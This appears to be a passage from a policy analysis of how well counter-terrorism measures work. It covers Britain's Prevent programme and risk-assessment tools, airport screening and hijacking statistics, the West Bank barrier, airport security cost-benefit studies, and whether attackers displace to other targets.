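Since a trial can be smaller when the base rate is higher, evaluators and governments both have a reason to look for the people at greatest risk and work only with them. That requires some way of identifying them. Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of future attackers (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95 per cent of everyone else (its specificity). If an agency applied it to a million people, of whom 1 in 10,000 would attack, the results would be:

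| | Would attack | Would not attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 49,995 | 50,085 |
| Cleared | 10 | 949,905 | 949,915 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 1 in 556 people flagged is a true case. For half of them to be true cases, the test would have to clear 99.991 per cent of the people who pose no threat. A second test of the same quality, given only to those already flagged, would flag about 2,580 people, of whom 81, or 1 in 32, would be true cases. This assumes the two tests make unrelated errors, but two assessors who read the same alarming school essay will often make the same error.

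The accuracy figures in this example are assumptions, because nobody knows the real ones for the tools that practitioners use. Another Campbell review, by Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues (2025), covered research published up to the end of 2021. It included 20 studies of six tools, with 1,106 participants. With five of the tools, an assessor works through a fixed list of factors and then makes an overall judgement. The sixth, a German scale for Islamist extremism, relies on a score.

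In research settings, assessors who used the same tool on the same person mostly agreed, with scores between 0.76 and 0.93 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only two studies tested agreement among practitioners at work, and in one of them some scores were as low as 0.47.

The most impressive result is for the TRAP-18, a protocol for assessing people who may be planning an attack. Across several studies, its scores correlated at 0.62 with the outcome. But in all of those studies, the researchers assessed people whose outcome was already known. Nearly all the samples in the review came from public sources such as news articles and biographies, which probably describe attackers in more detail than people who did nothing. An assessor who knows that a man planted a bomb may also find it easier to see warning signs in his past.

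None of the 20 studies assessed people first and then waited to see what they did. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues conclude that nobody should base an important security decision on these tools alone. They still think the tools are useful as checklists for planning support.

Britain's Prevent programme has used a newer tool, the Prevent Assessment Framework, since September 2024. A government board oversees its evaluation, including how well it assesses referrals, according to the Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques Response to Lessons for Prevent* (2026). Even a study that followed people over time would have trouble measuring the tool's accuracy, because people with high scores are the most likely to get support. If the support works, many of them will never offend, and their scores will seem to have been wrong.

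### Prevent and the Southport attack

Prevent screens people in turn through a referral, a police assessment and a panel. The National's *Record rise in people referred to UK's Prevent deradicalisation programme* (2026) reports 10,293 referrals in the year to September 2025, 39 per cent more than the year before. Panels discussed 2,159 cases and adopted 1,810. According to ASIS International's *Prevent program referrals*, about 1,000 people, or 56 per cent of those in the adopted cases, consented to support.

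The number of adopted cases rose by 117 per cent, three times as fast as referrals. Either the people referred were more worrying than before, or panels had become more willing to accept them. The Home Office suggests that publicity about the Southport attack contributed.

The Home Office says Prevent's work since 2015 has included interventions "to support over 6,000 people away from violent ideologies". The security minister, Dan Jarvis, restated this as more than 6,000 people "moved away from violent ideologies". His wording changed a description of the help people were given into a claim about what it achieved. Supporting that claim would require knowing what similar people did without the help.

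The National Audit Office reports that 58 per cent of people left Channel in 2024–25 with no further counter-terrorism concerns, and that repeat referrals fell from 34 to 21 per cent over a decade. Both figures are encouraging, but neither comes with a comparison group. If most people on Channel would never have attacked anyone, most will leave without raising concerns even if the mentoring did nothing. If the second figure is a share of all referrals, a surge in first-time referrals would lower it even if the number of repeat referrals stayed the same.

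Failures are easier to count than successes. The news aggregator HeadTopics, in *NAO Report Reveals Prevent Scheme Failures and High Crime Rates Among Referrals*, relays a National Audit Office count for the four years to July 2026. It found that 67 people referred to Prevent went on to commit or attempt terrorism offences, which include possessing terrorist material, and another 89 committed or attempted other serious crimes. These figures don't measure how often Channel's support fails, because some of these people may never have received any. There is also no matching count of successes, because nobody can list the people who would have offended without Prevent.

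The best-known failure is Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three girls in Southport on 29 July 2024, when he was 17. Prevent received three referrals about him between 2019 and 2021, prompted by his interest in school shootings and terrorist attacks. Officials closed the case because they saw no fixed ideology. A later review found that they had closed it prematurely and had enough evidence to escalate it, according to Counter Terror Business' *Prevent referrals at record levels*. The low base rate does not excuse this mistake, because people around him had already noticed the danger and reported it.

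But correcting the mistake makes the screening problem worse. Prevent now has a category for people who are fascinated by extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks but have no clear ideology. It accounted for 8 per cent of referrals in the latest year, or roughly 820. Hardly any of the people referred are likely to kill anyone. The Home Office and the counter-terrorism police still do not agree on when someone in this category should qualify for Channel.

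An evaluator who relies on what participants say and how well they cooperate will miss people who only pretend to cooperate. Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the MP Sir David Amess in 2021, was referred to Prevent in 2014, when he was a teenager, and staff ended their involvement too soon. He had manipulated the programme through "disguised compliance", according to The Week's *Prevent and the changing landscape of British extremism*. Until the murder, he would have looked like a success.

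David Anderson, the interim Independent Prevent Commissioner, reviewed both men's cases in *Lessons for Prevent* (2025). He describes their contacts with the programme as failed, and also draws lessons about online radicalisation, information-sharing and transparency. In April 2026 the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee reported that the referral system was unprepared for modern extremism, according to UK Parliament.

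The National Audit Office was more favourable in November 2026. It found evidence that Prevent helps the people it supports, and praised how agencies work together on Channel panels. But it considered an effect on terrorism "inherently difficult to prove", so it gave no conventional verdict on value for money. It also found that the Home Office had done too little to evaluate Channel, a failing that the difficulty of proof does not explain.

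### Secrecy, self-assessment and control groups

Glazzard, in *Improving the Evaluation of Interventions to Counter and Prevent Terrorism*, lists 22 obstacles to evaluation, including rare events, drawn from 25 papers and interviews with 15 experts and practitioners. He cites Davies and colleagues (2017), who compared 126 evaluations of counter-extremism programmes with 67 of programmes that help people leave gangs. They rated 64 per cent of the counter-extremism evaluations as low quality and none as high, compared with 15 per cent low and 30 per cent high for the gang programmes. Gang members can also be violent, secretive and suspicious of officials, so the nature of the participants cannot fully explain the difference. However, gang violence is more common than terrorism, which makes it easier to measure.

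Secrecy explains some of the gap. Agencies may refuse evaluators access to data or participants, and some programmes hide their counter-terrorism purpose, which makes it harder to tell how they were meant to work. Many evaluations remain unpublished, sometimes for good security reasons, but several of Glazzard's interviewees suspected that funders and providers also wanted to avoid exposing poor results.

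Reports by Britain's Prevent Commissioner may be "delayed, restricted or withheld" if publishing them would harm the functioning of Prevent, according to the *Community* page of Prevent Watch, a group that campaigns against the programme. A finding that Prevent does not work could plausibly fall under that rule.

Providers who assess themselves tend to report success. Before the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began as a British government unit, examined a group of deradicalisation programmes, many had claimed success rates above 90 per cent "after self-evaluation". The *Daily Express* reported this, as quoted in The Week's *Vast majority of deradicalisation programmes ‘ineffective’*. The providers may have been honest. If most participants were never going to attack anyone, a provider who counts every peaceful participant as a success could score above 90 per cent without doing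 anything.

Short-term funding adds to the problem. Researchers usually have to start a randomised trial while the programme is still being planned, because they need to assign people before anyone receives help. But funders often bring in an evaluator only near the end. If nobody measured the participants at the start, the evaluator can do little more than count workshops and attendees.

Evaluators also face an ethical objection to control groups, since denying help to a person at risk could endanger that person and others. Glazzard's interviewees disagreed about how serious this objection is, and he concludes that it is not overriding in principle. It assumes that the help works, which is what the trial is meant to test, and some programmes have done harm. The objection is strongest when the police already consider someone dangerous, and much weaker for a school workshop, which half the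 schools could receive a year later. For people who need help at once, researchers can compare two kinds of support, as the study of home support did.

### What money could fix

More money would pay for independent evaluators, better-tested questionnaires and follow-up that continues after a grant ends. It could also pay for a very large trial of primary prevention, in which researchers used criminal records to follow both the people who received the programme and those who didn't. If the programme cost £50 a head (an invented figure), giving it to 470,000 people would cost £23.5 million, about the same as Prevent's annual budget. That is a lot to spend on testing one programme, but a small part of the £3 billion that Britain spends on counter-terrorism each year.

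A trial of Channel would be limited by the number of people it supports. The 67 terrorism offenders counted by the National Audit Office come to about 17 a year. With 6,000 to 10,000 referrals a year, that suggests very roughly 1 in 500 referrals leads to a terrorism offence. A trial able to detect a halving of that rate would need about 23,500 people in each group. Only about 1,000 people a year consent to support, so filling both groups would take nearly half a century. The people panels take on are probably at higher risk than the average referral, and if 1 in 100 of them would offend, nine years might be enough. Several countries could shorten that by pooling their cases, if they ran similar programmes and shared the records.

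A shortage of money can't explain the state of evaluation in Britain either. In 2025–26 the Home Office left about £6.6 million of its £23.4 million Prevent budget unspent (28 per cent), and it has underspent for six years in a row. The National Audit Office saw "little justification" for such a large underspend when the Home Office had delayed some of its own research and admitted that local staff were under pressure, according to LBC's *Home Office underspent Prevent budget by third despite record demand*. More funding also wouldn't make funders less reluctant to publish bad news. Watson reports that some changes improved evaluation considerably, such as regular reviews in which funders and practitioners question their own measure of success. Her evidence is mainly interviews, but the changes are fairly cheap to try.

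The National Audit Office warns that the growing number of borderline cases raises the risk of inconsistent decisions across Britain's 159 Channel panels. If some panels offer support in cases that others would turn away, researchers could compare what happens to similar people in different areas. This would be less reliable than random assignment, because the areas differ in other ways, but nobody would have to withhold help for the sake of a study. The researchers would need records from all the panels, several years of follow-up, and an outcome more common than terrorism, such as violent offences of any kind.

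## What has physical target hardening achieved?

Evaluators of airport screening, the best-known success of target hardening, can start by counting hijackings, while evaluators of Channel have to estimate how many people would have turned to violence without it. Screening also has a clear starting date, because by 5 January 1973 the US government required every airline to search all passengers and their hand luggage for weapons.

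### Hijackings before and after 1973

The economist Landes wrote the first detailed statistical study, *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*. In his counts, which include failed attempts, hijackings rose suddenly in 1968 and collapsed in 1973.

| Period | US hijackings | US, per year | Hijackings elsewhere | Elsewhere, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–1967 | 8 | 1 | 19 | 3 |
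| 1968–1972 | 124 | 25 | 174 | 35 |
| 1973–September 1976 | 11 | 3 | 56 | 15 |

If hijackings in the United States had continued at the 1968–1972 rate, there would have been about 93 in the last period instead of 11. That difference is far too large to be chance. But the annual rate in other countries, where airports adopted screening later and more gradually, also fell, by 57 per cent. If American hijackings had fallen by the same proportion, there would have been about 40. On this rough comparison, something specific to the United States prevented about 29 hijackings in less than four years.

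An interrupted time series makes the comparison more exact. In its simplest form, the researcher fits an equation such as:

*hijackings in a quarter = a + b × time + c × screening + d × time since screening began + error*

"Screening" is 0 before January 1973 and 1 afterwards. The terms *a* and *b* describe the old level and trend, *c* is the immediate change in level when screening begins, and *d* is the change in trend. The method attributes any departure from the old trend to screening. That estimate is wrong if something else changed at about the same time, or if the old trend would have changed anyway.

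Much else changed too. Armed air marshals began flying in late 1970 and numbered about 1,200 at their peak. Cuba, the hijackers' favourite destination, made hijacking a crime in October 1970, and in February 1973 it agreed with the United States that each country would return hijackers or put them on trial. American courts became harsher, with sentences averaging almost 30 years between 1972 and 1974. The share of hijackers caught within a year rose from 15 per cent in 1968 to 60 per cent in 1972 and 100 per cent from 1973.

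The measures came so close together partly because the airlines had delayed them. *The Skies Belong to Us* (Koerner, 2013) describes how airlines used their influence in Washington in 1969 to block any security measure that might inconvenience customers.

### How many hijackings did screening prevent?

Landes used data up to the end of 1972 to estimate how hijackings responded to the risk of capture, the risk of prison and the length of sentences. He then forecast hijackings for the next four years, assuming no universal screening and a risk of capture that stayed at its 1972 level. He forecast 41 to 60 more hijackings than happened, although his conclusion puts the upper figure at 67. He set the 1972 risk of capture at 81 per cent in the forecast, but had earlier reported it as 60 per cent. With the lower figure, he would have forecast more hijackings.

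Landes tested whether American hijackings fell because a fad had ended, using hijackings abroad to measure the fad's strength. He estimated that halving the fad in the peak years would have meant 19 to 23 fewer American hijackings, while raising the risk of capture from its average of 45 per cent to 80 per cent would have meant 68 to 78 fewer. If the whole pattern were a coincidence of timing, American capture rates and sentences might also have predicted hijackings in other countries, but he found that they did not.

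The agreement with Cuba probably explains little of the fall in hijackings. In 1969, 96 per cent of American hijackers wanted to go to Cuba, but by 1972 only 25 per cent did, partly because word had spread about how Cuba treated them. Landes attributes about 55 per cent of the prevented hijackings to the searches, and the rest to the greater risk of capture once a hijacking was under way. If a quarter of later hijackers would have headed for Cuba, the agreement accounts for about a quarter of that remainder, or roughly a tenth of all the prevented hijackings.

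These tests make the fad and the agreement poor explanations for the whole decline, but they do not isolate the effect of screening. The estimate is the difference between a forecast and what happened, so it includes the effect of anything new in 1973 that the forecast left out.

### Did politically motivated hijackers respond?

A screening machine may deter someone who wants a ransom or a free flight more than someone prepared to die for a cause. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, looked for this difference in 826 hijacking attempts worldwide between 1947 and 1985. They modelled the number of days until the next attempt and estimated how each policy changed the rate of new attempts.

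After February 1973, the hijacking hazard for flights leaving American airports was about 80 per cent lower than the model would otherwise predict, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 58 to 90 per cent. When the researchers moved the starting date later, the effect was no longer significant, which suggests that something changed in early 1973. They could not tell which measure was responsible, because metal detectors, the agreement with Cuba and a rule placing police at every checkpoint all arrived within about a month, and the model treats them as one. A January 1972 order for tighter screening had not reduced American hijackings. It let airlines choose among methods such as identity checks and behavioural profiles.

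The hazard fell by about 63 per cent for hijackings without a terrorist motive and by about 47 per cent for terrorist hijackings. The second result was not statistically significant, and Dugan and colleagues conclude that the policies had no impact on terrorists. That conclusion is too firm, because with only 123 terrorist attempts the confidence interval runs from a 76 per cent fall to a 17 per cent rise. They acknowledge that the difference between the two groups is not significant either, so terrorists may have responded less than other hijackers or just as much.

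The test was also a poor measure of how detectors affected terrorists. Only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the United States, so nearly all the rest began in countries where the American rules did not apply and detectors came later. The definition of success is also a problem. The aviation authority counts hijackers as successful if they reach their destination and avoid immediate arrest or death, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 count as failures.

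Successful hijackings encourage imitation. Dugan and colleagues found that new attempts came faster after a cluster of successful hijackings, but not after a cluster of attempts in general. They also cite Holden's 1986 estimate that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States led to two more attempts. If so, a defence that makes hijackings fail also reduces later attempts, including some by people who never encounter it.

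Screening did not end hijacking. There were 20 hijackings of flights from American airports in 1980 and 21 in 1983, years that Landes's data do not cover. There were none from 1992 to 1999. The 19 hijackers of September 2001 passed through the screening system that had begun in 1973.

### The West Bank barrier

The most detailed study of a physical barrier against terrorism is about the one Israel began building in mid-2002. Palestinian attacks had increased sharply after an uprising, the Second Intifada, began in September 2000. Most of the barrier is a fence with sensors, flanked by ditches and patrol roads, and about 40 kilometres is concrete wall. Israeli forces patrol it and control the crossings.

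*The Situational Prevention of Terrorism* (Perry, Apel and colleagues, 2016) analysed 17,706 attacks from the West Bank between 1999 and 2011, recorded by the Israel Security Agency, the domestic intelligence service. Of these, 3,296 took place on the Israeli side of the West Bank barrier or its planned route. The study compared each quarter's attacks and deaths with whether construction had begun and how much of the barrier was in operation. Israel had built 495 of a planned 560 kilometres by the end of 2009. Because it built the segments at different times, the study could also examine each one separately.

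Suicide bombings, which the barrier was mainly meant to stop, had become rare by early 2005, when about half the barrier was complete, and stopped altogether in the last years of the study. Deaths on the Israeli side averaged 17 a quarter before construction, dropped steeply once it began, and stayed low. The total number of attacks also dropped, but the decrease did not last, mainly because of the segment around Jerusalem. About 250,000 Palestinians live in and around the city and can move freely between the two sides. Shootings declined there, but attacks with petrol bombs and knives, which need little planning or equipment, increased.

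The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Taken literally, the model implies that the completed barrier reduced deaths by about 185 a quarter, more than ten times the earlier average. Deaths cannot fall below zero, so the model fits the data poorly, and its effect sizes should not be used to predict what another barrier would do.

Perry and colleagues consider several rival explanations for the decline. Police numbers grew more slowly than the population. Israel reduced its use of house demolitions as retaliation, but studies have reached conflicting conclusions about whether retaliation works. The ceasefire of February 2005 came after most of the decline. The researchers also saw classified records showing that intelligence about specific, imminent plots had changed little between 1999 and 2009, which suggests that militants still wanted to attack. These records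 are useful evidence, but they come from an agency with an interest in the result, and outsiders cannot check them.

Military action is harder to rule out. Israel launched a large offensive in West Bank cities at the end of March 2002, just before construction started. In the equation, much of the offensive's immediate effect would appear as an effect of the barrier. The violence was also at its peak, and violence usually falls after a peak whatever a government does.

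Because the barrier was built in stages, its effect should be easier to separate from that of such events, since an offensive would affect every segment while a new stretch of fence would mainly affect its own. But attacks also fell in segments where construction had not begun, and attacks on Israelis within the West Bank fell about as much as those inside Israel. Perry and colleagues interpret this as protection spilling over into other areas, and suggest that the barrier demoralised militants and let the security forces pursue them more effectively. The same pattern could also mean that something other than the barrier caused most of the decline.

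There is some direct evidence that the barrier hindered attackers. Amjad Abidi, an Islamic Jihad leader behind several attacks, told Israeli interrogators that its construction had forced him and a colleague to change targets. His account deserves some caution because he gave it in custody and the agency that questioned him published it, but it is more specific than a correlation. The safest conclusion is that the barrier, together with the patrols, checkpoints and intelligence work around it, helped to reduce deaths in Israel by an unknown amount. Perry and colleagues say it would be a mistake to separate the barrier from these security operations.

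Whether Israel should have built the barrier is a separate question from whether it prevented attacks, and a count of Israeli deaths prevented does not measure the harm to Palestinians. Israeli governments have defended the barrier as a way to save lives. Palestinians and many foreign governments object that parts of it stand on occupied land, and that it takes farmland and cuts people off from fields, services and relatives. In 2004 the International Court of Justice advised that building it in occupied territory violated international law, but Israel rejected that conclusion. Palestinians and Jewish settlers have both challenged the route in Israel's Supreme Court.

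### What single doors and barriers can show

On 9 October 2019 a gunman tried to force his way into a synagogue in Halle, Germany, where about 50 people were marking Yom Kippur. The locked door withstood his shots and explosives, which almost certainly prevented a massacre, but he then killed a woman in the street and a man in a nearby kebab shop.

A barrier protects people only if it is in place and covers every way in. In New Orleans on 1 January 2025, a man drove a pickup truck into the crowd on Bourbon Street and killed 14 people. The city had removed the street's bollards to replace them. A police car blocked the road, but he drove around it on the pavement, so bollards in the roadway alone might not have stopped him either.

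Sometimes a small physical change is enough to block a method of attack. In November 1971 a hijacker known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from the rear door of an airliner with $200,000, and nobody has found him. Landes counts 17 attempts to copy him, all of which failed. A modification then stopped the rear doors of such aircraft from opening in flight, so anyone who jumped had to use a forward door and risked being hit by the plane.

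Barriers can also protect an attacker who is already inside. Airlines reinforced cockpit doors after September 2001 to keep hijackers out. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one of these doors to lock out his captain and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

Single cases like these show that a barrier can decide the outcome of an attack, but not how often it does. Nobody can count the attackers who gave up after seeing a guard, and reporters rarely write about bollards that were never hit.

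### A short list of sound studies

The wider search for evidence found very little. *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, a Campbell review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), located more than 20,000 studies of terrorism. Ten used at least a moderately rigorous design to evaluate a measure, and three of those were medical studies outside the reviewers' expertise. The other seven covered measures as different as airport security, harsher sentences and military retaliation.

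Metal detectors and passenger screening were among the few measures with a clearly favourable result. On average, there were 6.3 fewer hijackings per period, usually a quarter of a year, with a confidence interval from about 3 to 9. The studies of airport security also recorded a rise in other kinds of attack, possibly because attackers switched to them. The reviewers found no clear benefit from fortifying embassies. The effect of punishment is unsettled, because the review reports no discernible effect, but its only source, Landes, reports that longer sentences went with significantly fewer hijackings.

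The average for screening is less reliable than it looks, because all five studies behind it examine the same change in 1973, and four of them share authors and draw on similar records. Analysing one event repeatedly can expose calculation errors but cannot show whether screening would work as well in another decade. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates crime-prevention research, calls airport screening "Promising" against hijacking based on this review, but warns that the results may not apply to the security measures airports use now.

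Even so, this is better evidence than counter-extremism programmes can offer. The studies of screening and the barrier count attacks or deaths, while most evaluations of CVE measure attitudes. Better evidence is possible partly because screening and the barrier began on known dates, which an interrupted time series requires. Authorities also record hijackings whether or not they succeed, so nobody has to identify the people who might have attempted one. And an airport or a segment of fence is a defined place, so researchers know where to look for an effect. A mentoring scheme that expands gradually and works with people who may never attempt an attack has none of these advantages.

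The same features may also make hardening look more effective, relative to CVE, than it is. A CVE programme could prevent as many attacks as a metal detector without any visible change in the statistics. Researchers are also more likely to study a barrier when attacks have clearly collapsed than when little has changed. Hardening is better documented than CVE, but the evidence comes from a handful of natural experiments, in which governments made changes for their own reasons and researchers studied the effects afterwards. In both main cases, governments acted during an unusual wave of attacks, when some decline was likely anyway.

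### Is it worth the money?

A security measure can prevent attacks and still cost too much. Landes judged American passenger screening highly effective at preventing hijackings but wrote that its costs "appear enormous". He put the net cost from 1973 to 1976 at $194 million in 1974 dollars, or $3.2 million to $9.3 million per hijacking prevented, depending on how much credit the Cuban agreement deserved. These figures exclude the time passengers spent in queues. Screening would have been worth its cost only if being hijacked harmed the average passenger by the equivalent of $77,000 to $219,000. He did not put a money value on the benefits, which would have required pricing hijacked passengers' lost time and added risk of injury or death, among other things. A hijacking like those of 2001 would change the calculation completely, but screening did not prevent those hijackings.

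Stewart and Mueller (2014), in *Cost-benefit analysis of airport security*, raise the same objection to extra protection for airport terminals, the public areas before the checkpoint. They assess ten measures for a large airport such as Los Angeles, costing from $2.5 million a year for better police training to $60 million for sending all cars to remote car parks. One of their methods asks how likely an attack would have to be before a measure paid for itself:

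*break-even chance of attack per year = annual cost ÷ (loss from an attack × share of the loss prevented)*

Suppose an attack would cause a loss of $500 million (an invented figure). The police training, which Stewart and Mueller estimate would halve the risk, would pay for itself if that airport could expect one attack in 100 years. Even if the remote car parks prevented the whole loss, they would pay for themselves only if the airport could expect an attack about every eight years. In the United States and Europe together, 20 attacks on airports killed 64 people between 1998 and 2011. Spread over hundreds of airports, the risk to any one of them is very low. Stewart and Mueller conclude that attacks would have to be much more frequent to justify the extra measures, and that airports could perhaps relax some existing ones.

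Other analysts reach the opposite answer by assuming that an attack will happen and asking how much damage a measure would prevent. A 2004 study of Los Angeles airport by the research organisation RAND used this approach, and Stewart and Mueller take their cost figures from it. Stewart and Mueller reply that almost any measure looks worthwhile if the attack is certain. They are right on this point, because a city has thousands of possible targets and cannot protect each one as if an attack on it were certain.

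Another possible reply is that attackers choose their targets, so past attack rates are a poor guide to what a determined group will do. Stewart and Mueller accept that some terrorists plan carefully, but argue that most choices of target are close to random from the defender's side. A government can also reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, as a household does when it buys insurance. Stewart and Mueller reject this for public spending, which is a disagreement about values as much as evidence. They follow US government guidance, which recommends using average estimates instead of worst cases.

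Deterrence is a more serious problem for the study's suggestion that airports could relax existing measures. The observed attack rate is the rate with those measures in place, so if guards and cameras are the reason few people attack terminals, a low rate is no argument for removing them. The objection is much weaker against the argument against adding new ones, since the observed rate already reflects the protection airports have. It does not apply directly to passenger screening, which the study did not assess. Screening protects aircraft, where a single successful attack can kill far more people than one in a terminal.

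## Do attackers move elsewhere when a target is hardened?

Hijackings fell sharply after 1973, but the count doesn't show whether would-be hijackers gave up or attacked something else. If many attacked something else, screening prevented fewer attacks than the fall in hijackings suggests. This displacement can take four forms.

Attackers may choose another target. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, gives the example of terrorists who turn to tourists once business people have hired bodyguards. Attackers may also kidnap people on the ground instead of hijacking a plane, move to another place, such as a country with weaker security, or wait until the extra police have gone home. The clearest recorded shift in timing followed a military strike rather than a new barrier. After the United States bombed Libya in April 1986, attacks on American and British interests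 jumped for about three months and were back to normal within a year, according to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*. Sandler attributes the jump to terrorists bringing forward attacks they had planned for later.

### Hostage-taking after the metal detectors

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for displacement in quarterly counts of international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. A simple interrupted time series follows one kind of attack. Enders and Sandler modelled several kinds at once, with an equation of this form for each:

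*attacks of one kind this quarter = constant + effects of recent attacks of every kind + effect of each policy + error*

The model can therefore show whether metal detectors changed the number of kidnappings as well as hijackings. It can also show which kinds of attack are substitutes (one rises when the other falls) and which are complements (they rise and fall together). Enders and Sandler found strong evidence of both.

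Sandler reports that after airports installed metal detectors in 1973, there were an estimated 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, but almost 12 more hostage incidents of other kinds and 7 more assassinations. Together, these three kinds of attack rose by about five per quarter. The total leaves out threats and incidents involving diplomats, both of which fell.

Hijackings and other hostage-taking are plausible substitutes, because both can bring ransom, prisoner releases and wide publicity. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler plot both from 1968 to 1990 and note that they often moved in opposite directions, most clearly in the three years after January 1973. The switch may also have led to more deaths, since kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders has said that attackers replaced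 hijackings one for one with other complex attacks such as kidnapping.

The rate of substitution was probably lower than one-for-one. Landes counted about 15 hijackings a quarter worldwide from 1968 to 1972, so a fall of 14 must include many hijackings by people who were not terrorists. Someone who hijacked a plane to get to Cuba had no reason to kidnap a diplomat instead. Only about 15 per cent of the hijacking attempts that Dugan and colleagues studied had a terrorist motive. If the same share applied to the hijackings that disappeared, terrorists would have committed only about two of the 14, and two fewer terrorist hijackings a quarter cannot easily explain 19 extra kidnappings, sieges and killings. The increase also had other causes. Argentine guerrillas, for instance, were already kidnapping foreign businessmen before the detectors were installed. Some terrorists probably did switch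 methods, but these totals cannot show how many because they don't track individual attackers.

### Embassies

The evidence on embassies is easier to interpret, because few people attack an embassy for private reasons. The United States fortified its embassies and missions in October 1976. Sandler reports that attacks on American diplomatic targets then fell from about eight a quarter to just over three. Enders and Sandler found that fortification reduced barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. They also found that assassinations rose in the long run, as attackers waited for diplomats and military staff to leave the compound.

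Enders, Cauley and Sandler (1990), in *Assessing the impact of terrorist-thwarting policies*, found a different kind of displacement. Their interrupted time series covered four American policies between 1973 and 1986. Spending on embassy security protected American diplomats as intended, but it put diplomats from other countries, whose governments had no say in the policy, at somewhat greater risk.

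In State Department figures that Sandler reproduces, attacks on all kinds of American interests averaged 152 a year from 1973 to 1976 and 175 a year from 1977 to 1980. International terrorism was increasing generally, so the American share is a better guide, and it barely changed, from 38 to 37 per cent. Fortification seems to have made embassies safer without making Americans abroad much safer. This comparison is rough because it doesn't account for other changes in those years, but it may help explain why the Campbell review by Lum and colleagues found no clear benefit from fortifying embassies.

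### Airports

In *Airport attacks*, Duchesneau and Langlois (2017) argue that stronger protection for aircraft has moved risk to terminals. They compiled records of 635 terrorist attacks on civil aviation between 1931 and 2016. Hijackings, sabotage and suicide missions fell to negligible levels after September 2001, while attacks on the ground continued at about the same rate as before.

Their own counts only partly support the argument. Of the 635 attacks, 232 were on airports, and airport attacks have stayed between 0 and 10 a year since 1970, except in 1983 and 1992. If large numbers of hijackers and bombers had switched to terminals, airport attacks should have risen. Displacement may have kept them level when they would otherwise have declined along with the other attacks, but we cannot tell from the counts whether this happened.

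Even if attackers did move to terminals, the result could still be an improvement. The airport attacks killed an average of two people each, compared with 31 for sabotage and 158 for suicide missions, though the attacks of September 2001 account for most of the last figure. A bomber who attacks the check-in hall because he cannot get a bomb onto a plane will usually kill fewer people. In Halle, the locked synagogue door likewise diverted the gunman to less deadly attacks nearby.

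A group whose usual method has stopped working can also turn to a deadlier one. On 8 May 1972 the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP) hijacked a Belgian airliner and took it to Lod airport near Tel Aviv, where Israeli commandos stormed it. One passenger died. Three weeks later the PFLP sent three members of the Japanese Red Army to the same airport, where they took automatic weapons and grenades from their hand luggage and killed 28 people. Duchesneau and Langlois describe this attack as retaliation, so the failure of the hijacking may not fully explain the change of method.

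### Evidence for spillover protection

Criminologists have long studied what happens to crime near a newly protected place, and they have often found that it falls there too. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, tested whether this also happened after airports installed metal detectors. They used interrupted time series analysis on attacks by terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors were installed. This tested displacement better than worldwide totals would have, because only groups that had been attacking aviation could be displaced from it, and because it excluded the lone hijackers heading for Cuba.

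Hsu and Apel found that some alternative methods, types of target and weapons became more common, which is displacement, while others became less common, which is spillover protection. They conclude that displacement is far from inevitable. Their data come from the Global Terrorism Database, which begins in 1970, so they had only three years of attacks from which to estimate the trend before airport metal detectors were introduced. Groups that had attacked aviation by 1973 may also have declined later for unrelated reasons, which would look like spillover protection.

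Hsu and Apel disagree with Enders and Sandler less than it seems. Both studies found that some unprotected targets became more dangerous and others safer, but Enders and Sandler emphasised the increased danger, while Hsu and Apel emphasised the increased safety. In Enders and Sandler's model, metal detectors also reduced incidents involving diplomats, whom the detectors did not protect. This is spillover protection, although Enders and Sandler call it a complement.

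Hardening one target can also protect others, for several reasons. Attackers who don't know exactly where the protection ends may avoid unguarded targets too. A group that loses members in a failed attack has fewer people for the next one, whatever its target. Some kinds of attack also support others. If a group uses ransoms from hijackings to pay for bombings, stopping the hijackings will reduce the bombings as well. A barrier can also free security forces to pursue militants elsewhere, as Perry and colleagues suggest happened in the West Bank.

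### What decides which effect is stronger

Whether attackers move elsewhere depends most on their aim. Someone who hijacks a plane to get to Cuba needs a plane or a boat, so a working metal detector leaves him little choice but to give up. A group that wants its members released from prison needs hostages, but it can take them from a bus, an embassy or a private house. A group that wants revenge or attention has even more options, because it can attack almost any crowd.

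An attacker's skills can limit which other methods he can switch to. One person with a gun could hijack an airliner in 1970, but holding a kidnap victim for weeks takes several people, a safe house and a way to negotiate without revealing where it is. An established group can manage this, but a lone attacker usually can't and may turn to something simpler, like the attackers around Jerusalem who used knives and petrol bombs.

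The third influence is how good the alternatives are. An attacker who can choose among several similar embassies loses little when one of them gets a wall, but an attacker whose plan depends on one particular building may have no other target worth the risk. This difference also helps to explain why the same measure can produce both displacement and spillover protection. The terrorists who hijacked planes in the early 1970s, for example, included well-organised groups and isolated individuals, with different aims and different second choices.

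This explanation fits the findings, but researchers developed most of it after seeing them. A stronger test would be to predict which attackers will move and where they will go, then harden a target and check the predictions.

### Defending against someone who can see the defences

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) works out how a defender should divide a limited budget among several sites when the attacker sees the defences before choosing one site to attack. The defender knows how much she would lose at each site, but is unsure which sites the attacker values.

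With two sites, let *p₁* and *p₂* be the chances that an attack on each would succeed, *a₁* and *a₂* the values of success to the attacker, and *d₁* and *d₂* the losses to the defender. The attacker chooses site 1 if *a₁p₁* is greater than *a₂p₂*. The defender therefore expects to lose:

*chance of attack on site 1 × p₁d₁ + chance of attack on site 2 × p₂d₂*

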